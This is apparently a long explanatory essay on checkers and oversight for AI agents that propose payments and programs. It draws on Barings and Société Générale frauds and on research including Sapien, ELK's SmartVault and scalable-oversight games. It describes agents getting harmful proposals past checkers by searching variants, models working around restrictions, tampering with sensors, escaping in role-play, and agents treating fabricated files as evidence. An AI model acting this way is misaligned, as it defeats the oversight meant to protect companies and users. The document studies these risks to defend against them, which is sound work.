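Two checks can also fail together because the same payments are hard for both. Suppose 98% of bad payments are so crude that neither check misses them, and the other 2% are disguised well enough that each check misses half, independently of the other. Each check still misses only 1% of bad payments overall. But a quarter of the hard payments get past both, which is 1 in 200 of all bad payments. A capable agent trying to get bad payments approved would submit only hard ones, and one in four would pass.

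A company can estimate the overlap by running both checks on the same 10,000 payments that it knows are bad. If each check misses 100, the number missed by both should be about one for unrelated checks, about 11 for checks with *β* at 10%, and about 50 for the checks in the last example.

### Barings: one man in both roles

Nick Leeson joined the Singapore futures subsidiary of Barings, a British merchant bank, in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He also ran its back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades, so he could trade without authority and then falsify the record, which means *β* in the formula was 1.

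Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, summarised the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) for Parliament (Hansard, 1995). Leeson's hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and had reached £827 million when the bank collapsed in February 1995. The inquiry could not establish whether Leeson acted alone.

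In August 1994, the bank's own auditors reviewed the subsidiary and recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but Barings did not act on this. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), the group had about £350 million of capital at the end of 1994, so it might have survived if it had discovered the losses then. Most of the losses came in the following two months.

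Head office in London could have checked Leeson's requests independently, because it was sending the money that covered the losses, but it paid without verifying the requests or matching them to any trades. Managers generally thought they were lending to clients, but they did not ask why the loans exceeded £300 million when the clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. London's payments were real and outside Leeson's control, like the deposits that Société Générale's clearing broker recorded, but nobody at either bank used these figures to check the trading.

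### The assistant at Société Générale

Société Générale had separated the duties that Barings combined. Jérôme Kerviel traded, and an assistant in the middle office recorded trades and did the first checks on positions and earnings. The assistant reported to the operations division, which was independent of the traders, but his daily work was supporting Kerviel.

Société Générale's inspectors found that this assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. He had also entered seven provisions of more than €50 million each, including the one of about €1.5 billion, although such corrections were usually a few hundred thousand euros. On 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an email with a valuation of €1,464,129,513 in the subject line. The inspectors later calculated Kerviel's true earnings at that date as €1,487 million, and they thought nobody could have arrived at the emailed figure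 without knowing about the fictitious trades.

They called this an indication of collusion and left it to the courts to confirm, because the criminal investigation prevented them from questioning him. The Irish Times reported in *Kerviel in court over Socgen trading case* that the assistant appeared beside Kerviel at an early hearing. But the judgment of the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris (2010) names Kerviel as the person prosecuted, so that trial did not convict the assistant. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2012) convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data. The Cour de cassation (2014) partly quashed that ruling and sent it back.

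The separation would have been weak even if the assistant was honest. In July 2007 the middle office asked him about a gap between the traders' figures and the accounts. He asked Kerviel and passed on Kerviel's explanation unchanged, so the answer appeared to come from a department independent of the trader. An independent reporting line is therefore poor evidence of an independent check if the person in it gets both his work and his explanations from the trader.

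### What the fraud figures can support

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys investigators about frauds that people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases:

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
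| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

Groups of three or more caused a median loss almost six times that of people acting alone. ACFE attributes the difference partly to accomplices' ability to get around controls, which is plausible, but the survey can't show how large that part is. Each investigator reported the largest case they had recently completed, so the survey leaves out small frauds and undiscovered ones. Larger sums may also attract more accomplices, and investigators probably search harder for accomplices when more money is missing.

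Median losses were higher when the accomplice was a customer ($372,000) or a supplier ($240,000) than when it was another employee ($200,000). The same cautions apply, but accomplices outside the company can do particular harm when a checker relies on outside records, because a supplier who is part of the fraud will confirm a delivery that never took place.

### When the checker is a program

A rule-based checker may not be independent of the proposer, even though it can't be bribed. The same model may have written the policy and now power the agent, the agent may be able to edit the rules, or the policy may rely on approval from a second agent that reasons like the first. None of these requires collusion or intent to deceive, so a search for suspicious messages between agents could easily miss them.

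Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, tested a system in which the same model did both jobs. Sapien comes mainly from Google and writes a new policy for each task. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy is roughly this:

```
1. list_transactions    save the result as T
2. send_money           recipient sent money last week, according to T
                        amount equals that transfer

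Anything else: REFUSE
```

The policy bars the agent from paying before it reads the transactions, paying a stranger, or changing the amount. A fixed program enforces the policy by tracking which steps the agent has completed and what they returned.

The main safeguard, which Progent also uses for its first draft, is that the model writing the policy sees only trusted material, here the user's request and the tool documentation. The model then reviews its draft against a checklist. If a task depends on a document the agent hasn't fetched yet, such as a to-do list, the model leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has read the document. Some rules also rely on a language model to answer a narrow question, such as whether an email summarises a file accurately. Fooling that model removes only one restriction.

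Tiffany and colleagues then assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A simpler policy that only listed permitted tools ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacks misuse tools the agent needs, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks and the simple list ruled out 32.4%. The agent finished one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than it did with no policy.

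These are good results for a policy that no person wrote or reviewed. They show that a model can write useful limits for another copy of itself when the danger comes from text that only the acting copy reads. In most of the attacks that got through, the harm lay in the meaning of text the agent wrote, which a fixed rule can't judge. In 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon, and 1.8% on AgentDojo, the model had written a looser policy than it could have. For example, one AgentDojo policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money.

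The experiment does not measure how often the policy writer and the agent make the same mistake. Suppose a user asks for payment of "last month's Northgate invoice", meaning the one that was due last month, and the model takes it to mean the one dated last month. The policy then permits the wrong invoice and the agent pays it. Isolation doesn't help, because the misreading comes from the user's words. The checklist review may not help either, since the same model does it.

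Sapien's threat model has a related weakness, because it assumes that the policy writer's model is sound even when an attacker has altered the agent's model. This assumption is reasonable if the attacker changed only one copy of the model, but a fault acquired in training would be in both copies.

The choice of policy writer matters. On a subset of Toolathlon with 40 attacks per model, policies by Claude Opus 5 ruled out 34 and policies by Claude Sonnet 5 ruled out 25. Because the test assumes a hijacked agent every time, the difference comes from the policies. But Tiffany and colleagues always used the same model for the agent and the policy writer, so these tests don't show how much it would help to have a different model write the policy.

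### Rules and exceptions that the agent can edit

An agent can weaken a policy by changing a single rule. Suppose a company keeps its payment policy with the rest of its software, and a coding agent maintains all of it. Someone reports that a routine £5,200 payment keeps going to the finance manager for review and asks the agent to fix it. The agent raises the limit in Rule 4 to £6,000. This does what the person asked, but it also lets every agent in the company pay up to £6,000 without review.

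Exceptions need the same protection as rules. If an agent can add Northgate to a list of suppliers exempt from Rule 1, it can remove the protection against false Northgate account numbers without changing the rule. The settings that determine which version of the policy the checker loads also need this protection.

Removing the agent's write access is necessary but may not be enough, because the agent can ask another agent that has access to make the change. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as a *confused deputy* failure, in which an agent that has a permission uses it on behalf of one that doesn't. Language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. The report recommends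 checking authority again at each sensitive action and giving an agent that takes on a task only the permissions the task requires.

For a policy change, the checker should identify both the agent that submitted it and whoever originally requested it. If the original request came from an agent that the policy restricts, a person should decide.

### Agents that approve one another

A company with many large payments might replace the finance manager in Rule 4 with a second agent. The rule then requires approval from any agent other than the proposer. Two payment agents can satisfy it indefinitely by approving each other's payments. Neither approves its own, so this meets the old requirement that a clerk never issue a cheque against their own voucher. The checker can confirm that the approval is genuine, but it relies on the second agent to judge whether the payment should be made.

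If both agents run on the same model with similar instructions, many of their mistakes will coincide. Using different models only partly fixes this. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. This is a strong reason not to multiply two models' error rates as if they were independent, although the 60% isn't a value for *β*, because it leaves out the cases where only one model is wrong.

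Agents also influence each other while they work. In 2025, four agents in AI Village, a public experiment, were organising an event together. One of them, running on OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. An agent running on Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with its name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

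The agents ran on models from different companies, so a shared model can't explain the whole episode. They also shared a file system, and what one agent made up became the next agent's evidence. Current models may be less easily misled, but even a better reviewer needs a source that the proposer hasn't written. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its origin and having agents answer before they see anyone else's answers.

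Companies can look for some of these arrangements before they deploy the agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, sets out a test that uses only lists of what each agent may do:

1. Arrange the company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments. Two resources are far apart if their branches meet only near the top, and the distance can be up to twice as large for sensitive resources.
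2. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if they can exchange messages. Keep the arrow only if the resources the two agents can use are far enough apart to reach a chosen threshold.
3. Follow the arrows to find any agent that can influence, directly or through others, the agent that approves its access.

The test also checks for approvers that can influence the agents they approve, and for groups whose combined permissions cross a boundary the company wanted to keep. It separately reports any single agent that can approve its own access.

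In Parisel's invented example, one agent writes evidence that a second agent reads before releasing something to the first. The first agent can write to a finance resource, and the second can read an engineering one. The distance between them is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875, which just reaches the threshold, so the test flags the pair.

The threshold can miss agents that approve each other's work. The comparable distance within the finance division is only about 0.055, so two payment agents at neighbouring desks could do this without appearing in the results. A threshold of zero would catch them, but it would also flag almost every legitimate reviewer, because a reviewer has to read what the proposer submits. The test is more useful for finding unexpected connections between departments than for judging a pair of agents the company already knows about.

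A stateful checker could refuse an approval if the proposer has approved one of the approver's own payments that week. Three agents could still approve each other's payments in a ring, with A approving B, B approving C and C approving A. A simpler rule is to bar the approving agent from proposing payments. This prevents agents from trading approvals, though the approver may still make the same mistakes as the proposers.

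### Separate authors, rotation and outside audit

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) collects the methods regulators and companies use against collusion and proposes equivalents for AI agents. Three of them apply directly to a rule-based checker.

Separate authorship is the most promising measure. Idowu and colleagues argue that a team that tunes agents to perform well should not set the thresholds that trigger penalties for them. By the same reasoning, whoever builds the payment agent should not write or amend the payment policy. Barings illustrates the danger of combining two such roles, and Sapien's results support keeping the policy writer away from the material the agent reads. Neither directly tests whether a policy written by a separate author shares fewer mistakes with the agent.

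A company could run that test itself by having two models, or a model and a person, draft policies for the same task without seeing each other's work, and then approving only actions that both policies allow. Disagreements would reveal ambiguous requests, such as the one about last month's invoice. Requiring both to allow an action would also cause more false refusals. If each policy wrongly refuses 3% of good actions and the errors rarely coincide, the pair wrongly refuses nearly 6%.

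Evidence from human organisations gives rotation some support. In ACFE's survey, the median fraud loss was $65,000 where the employer rotated jobs or made people take holidays, and $128,000 where it did neither. But all 18 controls in the survey, including a code of conduct, were associated with lower median losses. Large employers were also far more likely than small ones to have each control, so some of the difference probably reflects the kind of company that rotates its staff.

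It is also unclear how much rotation would change for an AI agent. When a trader goes on holiday, a different person takes over the books, but the fresh agent that McCallum suggests may be a copy of the same model. The copy would start without the old agent's accumulated notes and false beliefs, and that might have ended the search for the 93 contacts. But it will still tend to misread the same invoice in the same way. Idowu and colleagues propose rotating model versions, the agents that work together and the configuration of the overseers, which would change more of the possible common causes of error. Each change also introduces new mistakes, so the company would have to repeat its tests every time.

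The survey's figures for outside audits are similar, with a median loss of $100,000 where outside auditors examined the accounts and $150,000 where they did not. Surprise audits, which may be internal, were associated with a larger difference, $74,000 against $149,000. Idowu and colleagues recommend choosing some audits of AI agents at random, so that an agent can't behave well only when it expects an inspection. Even a small sample can help catch a repeated error. If a policy has let through 50 bad payments and an auditor examines a random 2% of approvals, the sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them.

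The auditor then has to recognise the bad payment, which requires evidence from outside the system, such as the warehouse's report on whether the paper arrived.

Barings' outside auditor in Singapore, Coopers and Lybrand, described the subsidiary's controls as satisfactory for 1994, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with Leeson's control of both the front and back offices. According to the inquiry, more thorough tests by the firm's London office would probably have revealed how little support there was for Leeson's requests for money. The internal auditors, who were formally less independent, found the right problem and proposed the right remedy, but had no power to make the bank adopt it. A company that uses a gate can give its auditors some of that power by having the checker automatically lower the payment limit when a serious finding is not resolved by its deadline.

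## Proposals too complex for the checker to judge

A checker with a sensible policy, reliable records and an independent author still has to work out what a proposal would do. For a payment to Northgate Paper, this takes a few comparisons, because the request has four slots and the bank does what they specify. But suppose the company asks the agent to automate invoice handling, and the agent proposes a 1,200-line program that will run every night, match deliveries to invoices, correct the ledger and pay whatever is due.

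When an AI proposes a long program, a simple checker can still confirm that the code is valid, uses only approved libraries and came from the right agent. These checks don't show whether one of the program's hundreds of lines records an undelivered order as delivered. Rice's theorem implies that no checker can answer such questions for every program, and a simple checker can answer them for very few.

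Requiring the program to send each payment through the gate solves part of the problem. The checker can then judge the payments by its ordinary rules without understanding the code that produced them. The ledger corrections must go through the gate too, because the payment rules rely on the ledger. But 400 corrections of £75 might each look routine and together hide a missing £30,000. A long plan causes the same difficulty, even without code. Moving the supplier records to a new system might take 200 permitted steps, and whether the records survive depends on the order of the steps and on what other systems do in the meantime.

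### Refuse, approve or escalate

When the rules don't settle a case, the checker can refuse the proposal, approve it or escalate it to a person.

Refusing a proposal that is too complex to judge prevents any harm it would have caused, but it also stops useful work, mostly the long, complicated jobs for which companies buy capable agents. A refusal also leaves the agent with an unfinished task, which it may try to complete another way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, all with minimal real-world impact, in which the company's models often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A company that refuses complex proposals therefore still has to make sure the checker covers other routes to the same result.

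Approving proposals the checker can't judge keeps the work moving, but it also lets proposals pass because they are complex. An agent whose short, clear request was rejected might succeed with a long, obscure one, even if it had innocent reasons for making the request longer. This rule can be acceptable where the company can undo everything, such as in a test copy of the accounts, but it is a bad rule for payments.

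Escalating costs time and works only if the person can judge the proposal. Suppose one undecided proposal in 100 is harmful and would cost the company £20,000, each harmless one is worth £50, and five minutes of a reviewer's time costs £4. If the reviewer never turns down a harmless proposal, the average costs are:

| Response | Cost per undecided proposal |
|---|---|
| Approve | £200.00 |
| Refuse | £49.50 |
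| Escalate, reviewer catches 80% of harmful proposals | £44.00 |
| Escalate, reviewer catches 50% of harmful proposals | £104.00 |

With these figures, escalation is better than refusal only if the reviewer catches more than about 77% of the harmful proposals. If the reviewer can't follow the program either, refusing may be both safer and cheaper, although many companies treat asking a human as the cautious choice.

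### The hours that review takes

The share of undecided proposals largely determines whether a company can afford to escalate them. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day and the checker can't decide 2% of them, people have to review 200. At five minutes each, this takes about 17 hours a day, or two to three full-time reviewers working seven hours each. At 20%, it takes about 167 hours, or 24 reviewers.

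Five minutes is plenty of time to review an odd payment but very little for a 1,200-line program. At half an hour per review, even the 2% would take 100 hours a day. The review load probably also grows as agents improve, because companies give better agents longer jobs, which are the ones the checker can't decide.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an idea of how many cases a simple check can leave for review at a large AI company. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of internet access. A simple first scan, which looked for things like public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. People spending five minutes on each would have needed about 770,000 hours, or roughly 450 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude review them instead. Reviews at a gate would also hold up the agent's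 work, which this search of old records did not. A model that reviews another copy of itself may also share its mistakes.

Some researchers have studied when to call for review, so that a company can safely do less of it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the agent and the person as players who each decide whether to involve the other, and proves that minimal oversight is compatible with safety guarantees under certain conditions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets a threshold from sample data, as ConfGuard does, and gives formal guarantees when the overseer is weaker than the agent. A proposer that adapts to the checker can undermine such guarantees, because its proposals may no longer resemble the sample.

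### Why a low error rate may not last

Suppose a company writes 10,000 harmful programs to test its checker, and ten of them pass. The false approval rate is 1 in 1,000, which sounds safe. If a proposer tries *n* independent variants of a harmful program and each has a chance *f* of being one the checker misses, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If *f* is 1 in 1,000, the proposer has a 1% chance of finding at least one checker failure among ten variants, a 63% chance among 1,000, and a 99.3% chance among 5,000. The chance rises because the proposer looks at more variants, even though the checker is no worse than it was in the test.

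Complex proposals make it much easier for an AI to find a harmful one that the checker will approve. A payment request leaves little to vary once the payee, account and invoice have to match the records, but the same harmful program can be written in an enormous number of ways.

Real variants are rarely independent. If 1,000 versions differ only in variable names, the checker will probably treat nearly all of them alike, and they may be equivalent to no more than 20 independent ones, which gives a 2% chance. But a proposer that learns from each refusal can do better than random variation, so the real chance may be above or below 63%.

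The calculation applies whenever something selects proposals because they get approved. An agent does this if it drafts many plans, predicts which ones the checker will pass and submits one of those. Training can also do this, even if the agent doesn't know the checker exists. If a company rewards its agent for finishing tasks, and the agent can finish them only through approved actions, training reinforces whatever gets approved, including harmful actions the checker misses.

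An agent that makes an ordinary mistake, such as misreading an invoice and proposing the wrong payment, does so without regard to the checker, so the chance of a false approval stays at 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 separate mistakes, the chance that at least one passes is 63%, the same as for a search that tries 1,000 variants. But a careful agent might take years to make that many mistakes, whereas a search can try 1,000 variants in pursuit of one harmful result.

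A company can limit how many variants an agent can try on the checker by suspending it after, say, ten refusals of similar requests, which keeps the chance of a false approval at about 1%. Suspension doesn't help if the agent can predict the checker's answers and submits only the variant that will pass. The checker would then need a much lower error rate, with *f* at about 1 in 100,000, to keep the chance below 1% against 1,000 variants. Showing this with 95% confidence takes roughly 300,000 harmful test cases with no false approvals, and those cases would have to resemble the ones a more capable proposer would find.

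### The SmartVault

If nobody can follow the steps of a plan, a company might judge the plan by its results instead. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explore what can go wrong with this in a thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with a vast array of sensors and machinery. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the machinery, so they build an AI system to do it:

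1. A predictor takes what the camera has seen and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out.
2. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to predict their judgements.
3. The system searches for sequences whose predicted videos look good and carries them out.

Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and people would approve it because the predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. The search selects sequences by their predicted videos, so it doesn't favor a sequence that protects the diamond over one that only appears to.

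Christiano and colleagues think it is worth adding independent sensors, such as more cameras that watch one another, but they don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may get around them all. They also consider it dangerous for the owners to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They accept that developers could avoid the risk by not building systems that use predicted results to choose plans people can't understand, but they worry that such systems may work so well that somebody will build them anyway.

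The second reply is stronger than they acknowledge for a company with a gate. The company can't control what everyone else builds, but it can decide which proposals its own checker accepts. It can also choose results that are easier to observe. Tether, for example, judges a command by the operating system's record of what it did in a trial run. This works well for a rule about which files may leave the machine, but badly for checking whether Northgate delivered the paper, which the record doesn't show.

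#### Asking the predictor

Christiano and colleagues' own approach starts from the fact that the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, or it could not predict what the camera will show afterwards. They want to train a *reporter*, an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can see what happened, because people can't label the hard ones. They hope it would also answer honestly in the hard cases.

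However, two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. In the easy cases people are right, so the two give identical answers. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people labeling the training data make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake.

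In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for ways to get the honest reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) counts 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. ARC found a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals:

- Several entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a reporter can produce varied answers by picking at random among the situations that fit the video.
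- Others would reward a reporter if its answers help a second AI with some task. A reporter could pass useful information to that AI through its choice of wording, or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check.
- One entrant imagined a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time. Once the screen goes up between two frames, the human simulator's answer suddenly flips, although the world has hardly changed, so one could penalise sudden changes. But the predictor might describe the world in sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change with a large effect on the meaning, and an honest reporter would then change its answers suddenly too.

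These counterexamples describe ways a model might work, but nobody has shown that real models work that way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for methods that succeed even in the worst case, which is a much harder standard than most engineers use. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem as unsolved in the worst case and adds that such situations may or may not come up in practice.

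Experiments have been more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted simple statistical tests, called probes, to the models' internal activity. The probes could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, while the SmartVault's owners don't know them. In 2026, researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog still listed the problem among tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike those where a benchmark can measure success.

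Even with a good reporter, a company would not have a simple checker. The checker could apply a rule such as "refuse if the reporter answers that the camera is unreliable", but its decision would depend on a learned model that nobody can read line by line.

### Weaker judges and stronger systems

A company could instead have a trusted but weaker model judge proposals from a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the judge's chances of success change as the gap in ability widens. The researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it.

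They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 400-point advantage therefore means about ten wins for every loss. Each model had one rating for general ability, taken from a website where people vote on models' answers, and separate ratings for each side of each game. By fitting lines to these ratings, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable in general:

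| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The debate result is hardly better than the others, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The estimates also allow for the best possible chain of overseers, in which each model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

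The backdoor game is the one most like a gate that receives programs. A model tried to alter a program from a set of competition problems so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong answer on one chosen input. The overseer then read the code with the comments removed. More capable attackers did better, but only because more of their altered programs worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot. Even the strongest attackers won no more than about half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% is a projection well beyond the games' results.

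The overseer had some advantages in the other games. In the main debate test, better judges were more accurate, but better debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In Mafia and Wargames, the overseer's skill also rose faster than the opponent's. The task therefore heavily affects how quickly oversight fails as the gap grows. The exact percentages are a poor guide to current agents because these were simple games played by models from 2025 or earlier, which the researchers had told to cheat.

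Engels and colleagues also tested a game in which extra ability eventually stops mattering. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next of these numbers, and then 21. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings levelled off once they found this strategy. A program of a few lines that moves first will beat any opponent, however capable. Similarly, a simple checker for payment requests can withstand any AI, however capable, if its rules cover everything that matters about a payment. But no short set of rules can perfectly judge a proposal that is a thousand lines of code.

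A more capable model isn't always a better judge. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors. They had to notice a leak that, in its clearest form, was a value of the wrong type. They averaged about 61%, where guessing gives 50%, and the more capable models were not detectably better, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate difference. A fixed 20-line check got the best possible score, and the models scored close to 100% once they were told what to compare. A company that knows which comparison matters should write it as a rule, but it often doesn't know when proposals are complex.

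### Probabilistic verification

Sometimes the checker can process every step of a plan, but the facts it relies on are uncertain. A program that detects personal data might estimate a 45% chance that a document contains some. An ordinary rule needs a yes or no, so a company might count anything below 50% as a no. If an agent then combines this document with one rated at 25%, the checker counts both as safe and lets the result leave the company. But the chance that at least one contains personal data is 59% if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 70%.

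*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) carries the probabilities through the whole run. The work, mainly from Google DeepMind, uses Datalog rules like those of Palumbo and colleagues to describe how each tool passes on sensitive data. In one example, an agent removes confidential material from one file, joins the result to a second file and sends the combined file to a vendor. The first file has a 90% chance of being sensitive, the second has a 20% chance, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time.

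The first file is a danger only if it was sensitive and the tool failed. The chance of both can't exceed the smaller of the two, which is 10%. The combined file is sensitive if either part is, and the chance of that can't exceed the sum:

min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3.

If all three events were independent, the answer would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018, or 27.2%. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would block this email under the first calculation and send it under the second. The first is safer because failures often coincide, for example when two checks fail for the same reason.

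In general, the method looks for the worst case:

*R*\* = the largest probability of a violation under any pattern of dependence that fits the stated probabilities.

If the stated probabilities are right, the true risk can't be higher than *R*\*. Calculating *R*\* exactly means considering every combination of facts, and 40 facts have about a trillion combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem that involves only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer is never below *R*\*, so using it can cause extra refusals but can't make an action look less risky than *R*\* would. Solving this problem took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for runs of ordinary agent tools.

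They compared it with three alternatives on recorded runs of terminal commands, with the limit on risk set at 20%. One of these, Praline, is an earlier program that also calculates a worst-case bound, but it ran out of time on several runs and fell back on a looser one:

| Method | Runs over the limit that it blocked | Blocked runs that were over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for each fact | 71.6% | 98.6% |
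| Assume the facts are independent | 60.0% | 100% |
| Praline's worst-case bound | 100% | 97.9% |
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues' worst-case bound | 100% | 100% |

The researchers generated the probabilities at random and counted a run as over the limit if its exact *R*\* was above 20%. The perfect scores therefore show that the shortcut closely matches the exact calculation, but not that the method stopped real leaks. The researchers also left out the more complex runs so that they could calculate *R*\* exactly.

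#### What the bound assumes

As with any checker, the guarantee holds only if the agent cannot bypass the gate or change the policy. The failure rates used in the calculation must also be right. A company can estimate a tool's failure rate by testing it on examples with known answers and taking a cautious upper limit. If a tool makes no mistakes in 300 tests, for example, the company can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 1%.

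That limit holds only if the agent's files resemble the test examples. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker can't cause the tools to fail, for instance because the tools receive only trusted input or can withstand manipulation, and they leave it to others to show when this is true. A proposer that searches for wording the removal tool misses breaks this assumption. The 1% rate would still hold for ordinary files, but the tool would be receiving files on which it fails.

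The bound also applies to each run separately. A company that allows any run with a bound of up to 1% could average 100 violations in 10,000 runs without any run exceeding the limit. If a violation would cause great harm, the company needs a much lower limit or some other control on the total number of violations.

The bound stops being useful on long runs. If an agent combines 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, then in the worst case exactly one of them is always sensitive, and the bound reaches 100%. If the files were independent, the chance that at least one is sensitive would be 63%. The company can lower the bound if it knows how the facts are related, for example that files in the same folder tend to be sensitive together. Otherwise the checker will refuse the run or ask a person, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue.

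Finally, somebody has to describe in advance what each tool does to the data. This is easy for a command that copies a file, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to work out some commands by hand even in the fairly simple runs they tested. They consider it impossible to describe in advance the scripts that an agent writes during a run. The nightly invoice program is one of these scripts. The checker has no failure rate for it and no rule for how it changes the ledger, so it would still go to a reviewer unless the agent could supply a proof that the checker could verify.

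## Requiring the proposer to supply a proof

The nightly invoice program is too complex for a simple checker to judge, but the agent that wrote it is far more capable and may be able to prove something about it. A company can require the agent to include that proof in its proposal. The checker then only has to confirm the proof, which can be much easier than finding it.

Suppose a proposer claims that 2,027,651,281 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. A checker working alone might divide by one prime after another, trying more than 4,000 before finding one that worked. If the proposer supplies 44,021 and 46,061, the checker can confirm the claim with one multiplication. These two numbers are a *certificate*, evidence supplied with a proposal that lets a simple checker confirm a stated property of the proposal. The checker doesn't need to know how the proposer found them or whether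 the proposer is honest, because no incorrect pair would pass.

A certificate supports only the claim it comes with. Multiplying 44,021 by 46,061 to get 2,027,651,281 doesn't show that either factor is prime, so anyone who needs prime factors must ask for more evidence. If the policy doesn't exclude 1 as a factor, the useless answer 1 × 2,027,651,281 also passes.

### Certificates for everyday answers

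McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue in *Certifying Algorithms* that programs for complex tasks should routinely supply certificates. A *certifying algorithm* takes an input *x* and returns an answer *y* with a certificate *w*. A separate checker accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is the right answer for *x*. The work was partly motivated by an error in a program from the LEDA software library that tests whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, people had used the program intensively for years before anyone found the error.

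Suppose a company wants to split its accounts staff between two shifts, and certain pairs must work different shifts because they cover for each other. If a valid split exists, it serves as the certificate, and the checker confirms that each pair is separated. If none exists, the certificate is a loop of an odd number of people in which each person must be apart from the next. For example, suppose Ann and Ben must be apart, as must Ben and Cara, and Cara and Ann. If Ann works the early shift, Ben must work late and Cara early, which puts Cara on the same shift as Ann. The checker only has to confirm that the three pairs are on the company's list. Every impossible case contains such a loop, but the check doesn't depend on this because the proposer has to find the loop.

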